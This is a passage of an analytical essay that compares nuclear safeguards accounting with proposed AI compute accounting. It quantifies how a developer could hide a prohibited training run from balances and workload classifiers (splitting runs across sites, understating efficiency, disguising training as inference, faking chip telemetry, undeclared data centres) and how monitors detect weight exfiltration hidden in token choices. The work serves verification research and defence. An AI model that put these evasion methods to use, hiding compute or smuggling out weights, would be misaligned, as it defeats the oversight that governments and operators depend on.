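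This was a false alarm about diversion. The accounts correctly showed that plutonium was missing from the measured stock, but the clean-out found most of it inside the plant. Kuperman and colleagues call the resolution partial because the remainder could still exceed one significant quantity. That is correct, but recovering roughly 60 kg where the operator said it would be makes theft of the rest much less plausible.

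The time it took is more troubling. The IAEA could not order the one measurement that would have settled the question, and two more years passed after the matter became public. A state that had taken 8 kg could have given the same explanation and refused the same request.

Operators can also underestimate hold-up even when they allow for it. When the fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator Areva expected about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. In October 2009, two weeks into a clean-up, workers had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. The French Nuclear Safety Authority halted the work. Kuperman and colleagues describe the underestimate as almost five significant quantities, but 39 minus 8 is 31 kg, or just under four.

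Tokai-mura had a similar problem with scrap from decades of fuel research. According to press reports from the mid-1990s, the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of it was too impure for the detectors to measure accurately, and their readings were off by 10 to 50%. With a 10% error, the uncertainty on 150 kg is 15 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95% probability is about 49 kg. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough for laboratory analysis. Lyman found no public account of how the programme ended.

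### Tokai's 206 kg

In January 2003, Japan admitted that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since it began running in 1977 than it should have received in spent fuel. The shortfall was nearly 3% of the total, which implies a total of about 7,000 kg.

This is a shipper–receiver difference. The shipper's figure is an estimate that the reactor operator makes from how long the fuel was in use, because nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a sealed fuel rod. A flaw in the method causes a systematic error, so the difference can keep growing.

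A few months later, Japan revised its account:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
| --- | --- |
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Not explained | 59 kg |

Lyman asks how anyone could know the first three amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. The waste entry matters most. Recording, years after the event, that 106 kg had been discarded is the sort of correction the IAEA calls a MUF tuner, and it is convincing only to the extent that somebody measured the waste. The decay entry is more certain because the decay rate is known, but the amount still depends on the make-up of the plutonium when it arrived.

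The significance of the remaining 59 kg depends on how the errors behave over time. Suppose each year's uncertainty was 1% of that year's plutonium. If the errors were independent from year to year, σ for 25 years would be about 14 kg, and 59 kg would be more than four standard deviations, an obvious alarm. If the same error persisted throughout, σ would be 70 kg and 59 kg would be unremarkable. A reactor calculation that is consistently a little off looks more like the second case, so the 59 kg is weak evidence either way.

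This episode can hardly be called an alarm, because no test crossed a threshold on a particular day. The difference accumulated over a quarter of a century before Japan announced it, and revisions to the accounts removed most of it within months. The episode is weak evidence of diversion, and even weaker evidence that the accounts could have caught one, because 59 kg is seven significant quantities.

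### Sellafield's 29.6 kg

On 17 February 2005 an audit of nuclear materials at Sellafield, the reprocessing site in north-west England, gave a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), said this did not mean any material had left its plants, and described its accounting techniques as internationally recognised best practice.

Lyman's paper gives the 29.6 kg as the figure for Sellafield, but Kuperman and colleagues assign it to the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant. Lyman's version seems more likely, because he was writing in the same year and BNFL defended the figure by praising the measurements at its reprocessing plant.

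A MUF cannot be interpreted without its σ, and neither paper gives one. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year with a σ of 80 kg, an honest operator would report a MUF of 29.6 kg or more in over a third of years. At a plant that handled 2,000 kg a year with a σ of 20 kg, that would happen in 7% of years, so a MUF of 29.6 kg still would not trigger an alarm at α = 5%. At a small fuel plant with a σ of a few kilograms, the same MUF would be a very serious alarm.

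On the site-wide reading, this was an ordinary result that looked very bad in print, not a false or late alarm. Publishing a MUF without its limits of accuracy is likely to lead to headlines about missing plutonium. BNFL was probably right that no material had gone missing, but its best practice could not show that.

### The leak at THORP

BNFL described the nuclear material accounts at its Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) as the most advanced in the world while dissolved fuel was leaking from a broken pipe there.

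The pipe fed one of two accountancy vessels, the tanks where the plant first measures incoming plutonium. By the time anyone found the leak, 83.4 cubic metres of solution had collected inside the plant, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Several of the safety instruments that should have detected the leak were out of order. BNFL's Safeguards Department saw the first sign, an anomalous shipper–receiver difference, in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. It took another month to establish that there was a leak. The public heard about it on 9 May.

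This was a late alarm about a real loss. Nobody had diverted anything, but for eight months the accounts would have looked the same if somebody had been piping the solution away. Neither paper explains why it took a further month to get from the anomaly to the leak. Staff who have seen many odd differences turn out not to be real losses might naturally check the paperwork before the pipes, and by the Bayes calculation they would usually be right to. In this case the loss was real, and more solution leaked with each week of checking.

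BNFL's inquiry praised the Safeguards Department and excused the accounting system on the grounds that it exists to provide overall balances and is not meant to "track material on a more real time basis". Lyman finds this baffling because, four years earlier, BNFL and officials of Euratom, the European body whose inspectors also covered the plant, had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at THORP. He concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff.

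Neither paper considers an explanation that would clear BNFL of bluffing. The leak was in the pipe leading to the measuring vessel. If THORP's frequent balances started from the amount measured in that vessel, they never included the lost solution and could have closed perfectly every week. Only a comparison with the reactor operators' estimates would reveal the loss, and those estimates are rough. If THORP was handling plutonium at the pace of an 8,000 kg-a-year plant, 190 kg was about 3% of nine months' input, the same share as the gap at Tokai. This explanation is hardly reassuring, because a diverter could also remove plutonium before it reached the vessel.

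Euratom had the operator's accounts and independent process data, ran its own statistical tests, and had the same one-month goal as the IAEA. Lyman found no indication that its inspectors noticed the leak any sooner. The loss was 24 times the amount they were supposed to detect. After the inquiry, BNFL recommended a separate tracking system to catch leaks and misdirected material promptly.

### Uranium metal in Iran

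In 2011 the IAEA verified the stock at Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories. The material included natural uranium metal and process waste from conversion experiments that Iran carried out between 1995 and 2002. The amount the IAEA measured differed from the amount the operator had declared by 19.8 kg.

This is a trivial amount by weight, about a five-hundredth of a significant quantity. The IAEA doesn't list unmatched shipments between countries below about that size. The case was still worth pursuing because uranium metal is the form that weapons use, and a gap in the records of old metal experiments might mean that some of the work went unreported.

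In August 2012, after further analysis and some explanations from Iran, the IAEA said it had reduced the discrepancy, but in early 2013 it had still not fully resolved it. From 2022, the Director General's reports to the Board included a discrepancy over uranium metal that Iran had dissolved. By then the main dispute had shifted from the amount of material to undeclared material at undeclared places and whether Iran would answer questions.

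The Board worked its way up the steps slowly:

- On 8 June 2022 it called on Iran to help "clarify and resolve all outstanding safeguards issues", as the IAEA (2023) later recorded.
- On 17 November 2022, after the Director General had reported no progress, it decided that action was "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18.
- On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance because of repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. A Persian text of a later IAEA report, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت درباره برنامه* (2026), gives this history.
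- In September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

The case reached the Security Council almost four years after action was called "essential and urgent". The 2025 finding rested on Iran's lack of cooperation, and no MUF test could have produced it.

The IAEA noticed the discrepancy, explained part of it, and reported the rest to the Board along with many larger questions. The alarm was neither false nor late, but it is still unknown whether the discrepancy indicated a diversion.

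Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November 2026 that the agency had not been able to verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% (roughly ten significant quantities) or another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium. The article also quotes the Director General's report that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This wording is nearly that of paragraph 19, but no alarm led to it, because calculating MUF requires a closing inventory and nobody can take one.

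Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack, but that it is committed to resuming safeguards when conditions permit, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months. This does not show that the findings caused the military action, and the finding of June 2025 was not a statistical error. But a government that expects to be bombed after an adverse finding has a strong reason to keep inspectors away from any discrepancy, even an innocent one.

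## Can AI compute be accounted for like nuclear material?

Several researchers have proposed similar bookkeeping for artificial intelligence (AI) that would track computing work, or compute, instead of plutonium. Developers make a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, often for months. Specialists measure compute in chip-hours or in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations (single additions and multiplications) that the chips carry out.

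Governments that agreed to limit the training of dangerous models would need a way to check on each other. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), compute suits this purpose because outsiders can detect the large, power-hungry sites it needs, states can restrict access to the chips, and compute can be measured in FLOP and regulated by that number. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), the other things a developer needs are less suitable, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

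The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium for a similar reason. Getting the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

### No agreement in force

By late November 2026, no international agreement in force appeared to limit AI compute or to require anyone to monitor it. The nearest equivalent is domestic law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and puts extra duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules rely on figures the developers report themselves. This is like a nuclear operator declaring its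 material with no inspector to check the declaration.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither account mentions a limit on compute. President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

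National export controls may be the nearer prospect. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already restricts sales of advanced chips, and it might one day also restrict how much compute foreign customers can rent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers should then report each customer's compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year, with billing and utilisation records as support. The formula is

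compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work actually uses.

### The compute balance

Baker and colleagues define compute accounting as a comparison between all the compute an operator used and the compute that its declared activities explain. In its simplest form the balance is

unexplained compute = (chips × hours available) − declared and verified use

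Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Power meters show that 50,000 of these were idle, and inspectors have verified declared work that used 650,000. That leaves 20,000 chip-hours unexplained. If the chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 35% of it, the unexplained compute is 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/400 of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

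Most of the nuclear terms have a counterpart:

| Nuclear accountancy | Compute accounting |
| --- | --- |
| Material balance area | A data centre, or all the data centres of one operator or state |
| Receipts | Chip-hours available |
| Shipments and measured discards | Verified work and verified idle time |
| Opening and closing stock | None |
| MUF | Unexplained compute |
| Sigma-MUF | The error in unexplained compute when nothing is hidden |
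| Significant quantity | A training run of a stated size, for example 10^25 FLOP |
| Diversion | An undeclared run of that size or more |
| Diversion into MUF | Hiding the run within the error of the balance |
| Diversion into D | Declaring work that the chips never did |
| Undeclared plant | A hidden data centre |

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use such a balance to prove that it did not carry out a forbidden run in its data centres. The developer would have to show that verified workloads add up to the data centres' full capacity and that none of those workloads contributed to the run. The total never matches capacity exactly, so the developer needs an allowance for error. To rule out one 10^25 FLOP run in a month, inspectors would have to account for 89% of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips, and 99.9% across a hundred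 such sites.

### Counting chips

The comparison works best for the chips themselves, which an inspector can count like fuel assemblies at a reactor and check against the records.

Inspectors could also follow chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This would allow a simple item balance, in which inspectors subtract the chips they find from the chips made to get the number missing. The balance would start with a gap of about 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to their owners from public sources.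 Most of the others probably belong to ordinary smaller companies, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

Uranium and plutonium are easier to track than AI chips in one respect, because they are rare and emit radiation, while a chip in a warehouse emits nothing that a detector at the gate could pick up.

### Compute cannot be stored

Unused chip-hours can't be stored, so there is no stock to measure at the end of the month. Compute balances therefore avoid the errors in measuring the closing stock that carry over from one nuclear balance to the next. They share only lasting errors, such as those from a badly calibrated meter, which bias every month in the same direction.

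It also rules out the accountant's last resort, a physical search for what is missing. When 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Tokai-mura, the operator could eventually open the gloveboxes and look. Nobody can measure in April what a chip did in March. Inspectors have only what meters, cameras and logs recorded at the time. If the operator has kept the data and code, they can rerun parts of the declared work to check the declared results, but this tells them little about the unaccounted-for hours.

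Chip-hours cannot be stored, but a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it next month, so small thefts of compute add up as small thefts of plutonium do. The finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

### A worked example

The following assumptions are illustrative:

- The run to detect takes 10^25 FLOP.
- Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit numbers, and the run uses 35% of it.
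- A site has 100,000 chips, which are available for all 720 hours of a month.
- The error of the balance has a standard deviation of 1% of the chip-hours available. This is the figure for plutonium reprocessing, borrowed for comparison, and does not come from tests in data centres.
- The inspectors raise an alarm only for missing compute, with a false-alarm probability of 5%.

The run needs 10^25 / (0.35 × 10^15) = 2.9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7.9 million chip-hours. That is about 4,000 chips running for twelve weeks, near the lower end of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale.

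One site offers 100,000 × 720 = 72 million chip-hours a month, so σ is 0.72 million. The run uses 7.9 million chip-hours, which is 7.9 / 0.72 = 11σ, so the inspectors would almost always detect it. To avoid detection, the developer has to spread the run over more sites or more time.

Suppose a state has 100 such sites and puts a hundredth of the run on each. If the errors at different sites are independent, σ for the total grows by a factor of √100, to 7.2 million chip-hours, and the run is 1.1σ. If all the sites share the same error, for example because their meters come from one badly calibrated batch, σ grows by a factor of 100 and the run is 0.11σ. The detection probabilities follow from the formula used for MUF:

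| Where the run is hidden | σ, chip-hours | Size of the run | Detection probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site, one month | 0.72 million | 11σ | Almost 100% |
| One site, spread over a year, same error all year | 8.6 million | 0.92σ | 23% |
| 100 sites, one month, independent errors | 7.2 million | 1.1σ | 29% |
| 100 sites, one month, shared error | 72 million | 0.11σ | 6% |

The detection probability in the bottom row, 6%, is the same as for a loss of 8 kg at the 8,000 kg plutonium plant. With a shared error of 1%, a monthly balance could detect the run with 95% probability only up to about 335,000 chips.

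A hundred sites of this size would hold 10 million chips, about half the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count, so the bottom two rows describe a balance for a very large country or a group of countries. A smaller state would have a better balance.

Spreading a training run across sites is also harder than taking a little plutonium from many cans, because the chips have to exchange results as they work. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the best centralised training. If they can't, a balance for each site gives more protection than the bottom two rows suggest.

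### What a chip did with its hours

The 1% error is optimistic. Counting active chip-hours is fairly easy, and Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Estimating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken is harder, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the kind of work, the hardware and the programming.

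If this estimate alone has a standard deviation of 10%, σ at the single site rises from 0.72 million to 7.2 million chip-hours. The chance of detecting the run within one month then falls from almost 100% to 29%, even though every chip is counted correctly.

A wrong assumption about utilisation also biases the balance. If the site does only honest training at 35% utilisation, but the inspectors assume 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved in training, they would accept only 70% of the chip-hours as explained. The other 21.6 million chip-hours would look like nearly three hidden runs, and an honest operator would set off an alarm every month.

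If the inspectors instead assume 35% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the declared work needs only 70% of the chip-hours it seems to need. The operator could use the rest for almost four undeclared runs a month without creating a gap in the balance. A dishonest operator therefore benefits from looking inefficient, much as the operator of a plutonium plant benefits from overstating σ.

Repeated operations cause a similar problem, because chips often recompute intermediate results during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors always allowed for the extra 50%, an operator who avoided recomputation could hide one run of the same size for every two it declared.

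Baker and colleagues set out three ways to close the balance:

- Assume that the operator ran the declared work efficiently, and convert its FLOP into chip-hours.
- Estimate the operations the chips really carried out from their power use, and limit how many of them may be repeats.
- Check that the pattern of power use and data traffic over time fits the declared work.

The efficiency assumption penalises an honest but inefficient operator, so they suggest giving such operators technical help. Forbidding all repeats would make training much less efficient. An operator might also complete a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its physical pattern, and they recommend more research on whether this is possible. The closest nuclear equivalent is probably the reactor operator's calculated estimate of the plutonium in spent fuel.

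### A significant quantity that shrinks

The physics of plutonium does not change, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

If better algorithms allowed a developer to match the example run with 10^24 FLOP, the smaller run would take 0.8 million chip-hours. At the single site with 1% error, that would be only 1.1σ, and the chance of detection would be 29%. To detect such runs as reliably as before, inspectors would have to lower the significant quantity and improve their instruments tenfold.

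Ansari lists other ways around a threshold. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its output to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. An adaptation using 10^23 FLOP would be 0.11σ at the single site, and inspectors would detect it about 6% of the time. Models can also gain abilities by using more compute on each answer, without any new training run.

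Domestic regulators face pressure to raise their thresholds, because ordinary training runs keep growing. One group that Ansari cites recommends raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that it still singles out the most powerful models. An agreement that kept 10^25 would cover more and more commercial work, while one that raised it would allow runs that it was meant to prevent, a choice the IAEA has never had to make for plutonium.

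### Data centres that nobody declared

A material balance covers only the sites included in it. Baker's review of the nuclear record finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. It also finds that others discovered the weapons programmes involved, or the states abandoned them, before anyone built a bomb.

Hidden data centres may be the greater weakness in accounting for AI compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand of the chips in the example could finish the 10^25 FLOP run in 33 days. A state could therefore keep accurate records at every declared site while training the model in an undeclared data centre near the 10-megawatt detection limit.

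Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of frontier chips. A serious search could find more, because the catalogue covers only large sites and uses only public sources. But small sites are harder to find, because they employ fewer people who might reveal them and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to check.

The more unusual hiding places are less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could build a data centre for 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, and that using an ordinary industrial building would be much easier. Equipment could arrive there in normal deliveries, and workers would not attract attention.

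Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focus more on keeping monitored chips within the rules than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only once, when the agreement began. That would help a lot, but the chips already hidden by then could still be enough for a prohibited run.

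A cheater can also combine the methods, much as a state can split a plutonium theft between D and MUF. Baker and colleagues warn that a small violation in declared data centres and another in hidden ones could add up to a large one, and suggest setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

### What the proposals borrow from the IAEA

Baker and colleagues start from the IAEA's division of its task into checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. They also borrow some practical arrangements. Inspectors would read the instruments' logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample of the instruments to check for spying equipment.

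Their steps for handling an unclear result resemble the IAEA's: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, and then more intrusive checks. The next step is to demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips, which goes beyond what IAEA inspectors can order at a plutonium plant. A false alarm that paused a site of 100,000 chips would cost nearly $5 million a day, at the $2 per chip-hour that they assume for an H100.

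*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification at declared chip clusters. It cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance and its more than 23,000 seals as precedents. The treaty would rely on cameras and inspectors as much as on accounting for the chips. Nuclear experience supports this approach at large sites, where accountancy alone is a weak safeguard.

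Ansari borrows a standard of security under which tampering must leave traces that inspectors can find later, like a broken seal. Governments might be able to make chips that meet this standard, though they cannot make chips that a determined state could not tamper with. The technology is not ready, and Ansari cites estimates that counters built into chips to record their operations would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips had them.

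Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one. She asked how complex each would be for AI, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three of them show the range:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
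| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more, such as summaries of their compute use | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

The inventory listing matters most for a balance, because the IAEA uses it to calculate MUF. Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand such lists, not because hardware is hard to count. The list would also cover only the equipment, so inspectors would still need to find out how the operator used it.

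Her ratings reflect how soon somebody could start more than how much a tool would detect. Epoch AI's catalogue already resembles the database she recommends, and it gives locations for only about a seventh of the chips.

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking rules on large-scale training would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control had managed. He based this partly on the strongest nuclear verification systems, which have no known major failures. But there have been only a few known attempts at serious violations under those systems. A reprocessing plant whose accounts have a 6% chance of detecting a diversion would also have no known failures if nobody had tried to divert anything.

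### The sceptics

Some people doubt that compute is the right thing to count. Ansari quotes a critic who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that controlling it would require control over computing in general. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a Help Net Security article, argues that software leaves nothing to weigh or count, and that a model's code gives no outward sign of whether it will obey an order to hold fire. The article still suggests starting with compute, tracked as inspectors track nuclear material. A compute balance could show that somebody trained a large model without declaring it, but not whether a declared model is safe.

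In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) accepts compute as a reasonable thing to monitor for now, but worries more about the politics. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check compliance, each side might ask about the other's chip inventories, networks and utilisation. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Fearing this, each side would restrict its data. That would make the balance less certain, and the other side would then ask for more access.

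Baker and colleagues hope to solve this circular problem with computers that both sides trust. These would examine the sensitive data and release little more than a verdict. That could work, but the systems need much more development, and Daley considers it conjecture that they would withstand a hostile state. Inspectors would also want to know how close the balance came to the threshold, which a bare verdict leaves out.

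Daley also doubts that better instruments would settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963, when seismographs could not always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a compute agreement could similarly reject it over any remaining chance of a hidden run.

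Daley's last objection is that a system which detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In the example, the whole site could finish the run in 79 hours, so the monthly balance might detect it with near certainty and still be weeks late. Closing the balance every day would help at that site, but not against a run that takes a small share of the chips for months. He therefore wants checks that work during training, and a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious site.

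## Setting false-alarm rates for automated compute monitors

Because a monthly compute balance can come too late, several groups have developed automatic checks on single workloads. A workload is one job the chips carry out, such as answering a user's request or training a model for an hour. A balance gives inspectors one result per site each month, while automatic checks could give them a million a day, any of which could be a false alarm.

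### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a declared workload by repeating part of it. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares its code, data and intermediate results, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts to see whether they get the same output. Most published tests of this method concern inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests.

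A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, weighted by the scores. The random draw uses a number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. A verifier who has the model and the seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token.

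Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tried this on three open models, and more than 98% of the tokens matched. Most of the mismatches come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many requests it is handling. These differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request gave 80 different answers, even though the model always took the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

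Hardware faults and software errors can also cause mismatches when nobody is cheating. A cosmic ray can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, and nobody had noticed it for weeks. A verifier re-running that traffic would have found mismatches throughout.

Karvonen and colleagues treat verification as a hypothesis test, much like the test on MUF. The null hypothesis is that the operator used the agreed model and settings, and that harmless noise explains any differences. For each token, they measure how far the operator's choice scored below the verifier's choice. They average this over a batch of tokens and flag the batch if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. They generated about a million tokens for each of nine configurations per model, and judged detection at a false-positive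 rate of 1% per batch.

An operator might secretly run a 4-bit version of the model, which saves memory by rounding the model's numbers coarsely. The test detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect milder rounding. On one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect slightly more random token sampling when the honest runs came from two types of chip, because the second type widened the range of normal results. It could detect this when both sides used the same chips and software.

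They also had to decide which deviations to treat as honest. One widely used software package, running the correct model, deviated about as much as deliberately rounding the model's working memory did. They left its deviations out of the normal range, so a company that used the package in good faith would face false alarms.

*TOPLOC* describes a method that compares a model's internal values instead of its tokens. Its developers report no false positives and no missed changes in tests that covered several types of chip and included changes of numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues write that the method's single threshold fails to detect small changes such as coarser rounding. The developers' own results are a weak guide to what other people will find.

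### Telling training from inference

Inspectors could also classify workloads without rerunning them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, reading nine built-in counters, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They trained a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads. It detected 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other runs as training.

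They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. Average accuracy was 92%, but accuracy on the hardest disguise was only 43%. The method also relies on genuine counter readings, which an operator who controls the software could fake.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid this weakness with a probe clamped around the chip's power cable, which takes ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200, their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Training is recognisable mainly by the step that updates the model's numbers, during which the chip draws less power for a moment. They tested four disguises, which slowed training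 by 28% to 69%:

| Disguise | Training detected, classifier trained on honest work only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the update into chunks | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the chip | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Updating only a few added numbers, mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra rule that looks for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

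Gargiulo and Kulp set the extra rule's threshold so that it would not relabel any genuine inference or non-AI recording as training, which guarantees zero false alarms on those recordings. They had 420 non-training recordings, and even a test on 420 new ones with no false alarms would not rule out a true rate as high as 0.7%. By the same arithmetic as for repeated balances, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent trials is still 5% when the true rate is about 3/n.

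### A million checks a day

At a false-alarm probability of 0.01% per check, a million checks of honest activity a day produce on average 100 false flags a day, or 36,500 a year. To average one a year, the probability per check has to be 1 in 365 million, or about 3 in a billion.

If the errors followed a bell curve, this would put the threshold at 5.8 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 at 0.01%. A violation would have to shift the result by 7.1 standard deviations to have a 90% chance of detection. The threshold also requires a very accurate estimate of σ. If the true σ is 1.3 times the estimate, the inspectors get about 1,300 false flags a year instead of one. By the 3/n rule, confirming the promised rate would take more than a billion honest checks without a false flag, or three years at a million checks a day.

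Published false-alarm rates are far higher than this. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier judged each chip once a day, a site with 100,000 chips that ran only inference would get about 3,000 false flags a day. Hidden training is presumably rare, so nearly every flag would be false, as with the material balances.

The unit of a false-alarm rate matters as much as its value. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) want to stop a hacked server from smuggling out the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by hiding them in its choice of tokens. The operator logs all answers, re-runs a random sample on a separate server and passes large discrepancies to a security team. With 1 terabyte of weights and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, they estimate that this would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

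The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the text. If the rate is per token, an honest 500-token answer would contain at least one flagged token 99% of the time at the higher rate and 5% of the time at the lower one. Both rates are far too high to alert the security team to every flagged token. The paper leaves whoever deploys the system to decide how to combine the flags.

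*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest way to combine results from individual tokens, which is to raise an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. This rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams, each made up of 250 answers, across four models. Honest re-runs differed from the original somewhere in 41% to 87% of answers, depending on the model. The rule also missed one of the two attacks every time, because the stolen data sat in tokens that looked only mildly suspicious.

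Repeating a flagged check helps if the error is random, but not if it is systematic. Inspectors can re-run a stored workload as often as they like, which they cannot do with a shipment of plutonium that has left the plant. If they re-run the day's 100 false flags on a different machine, which independently gives a false result 0.01% of the time, about four flags a year would remain. But a software bug would produce the same mismatch again if both machines run the faulty code. If bugs cause only one false flag in 100, one a day will remain, and further runs of the same code won't remove it.

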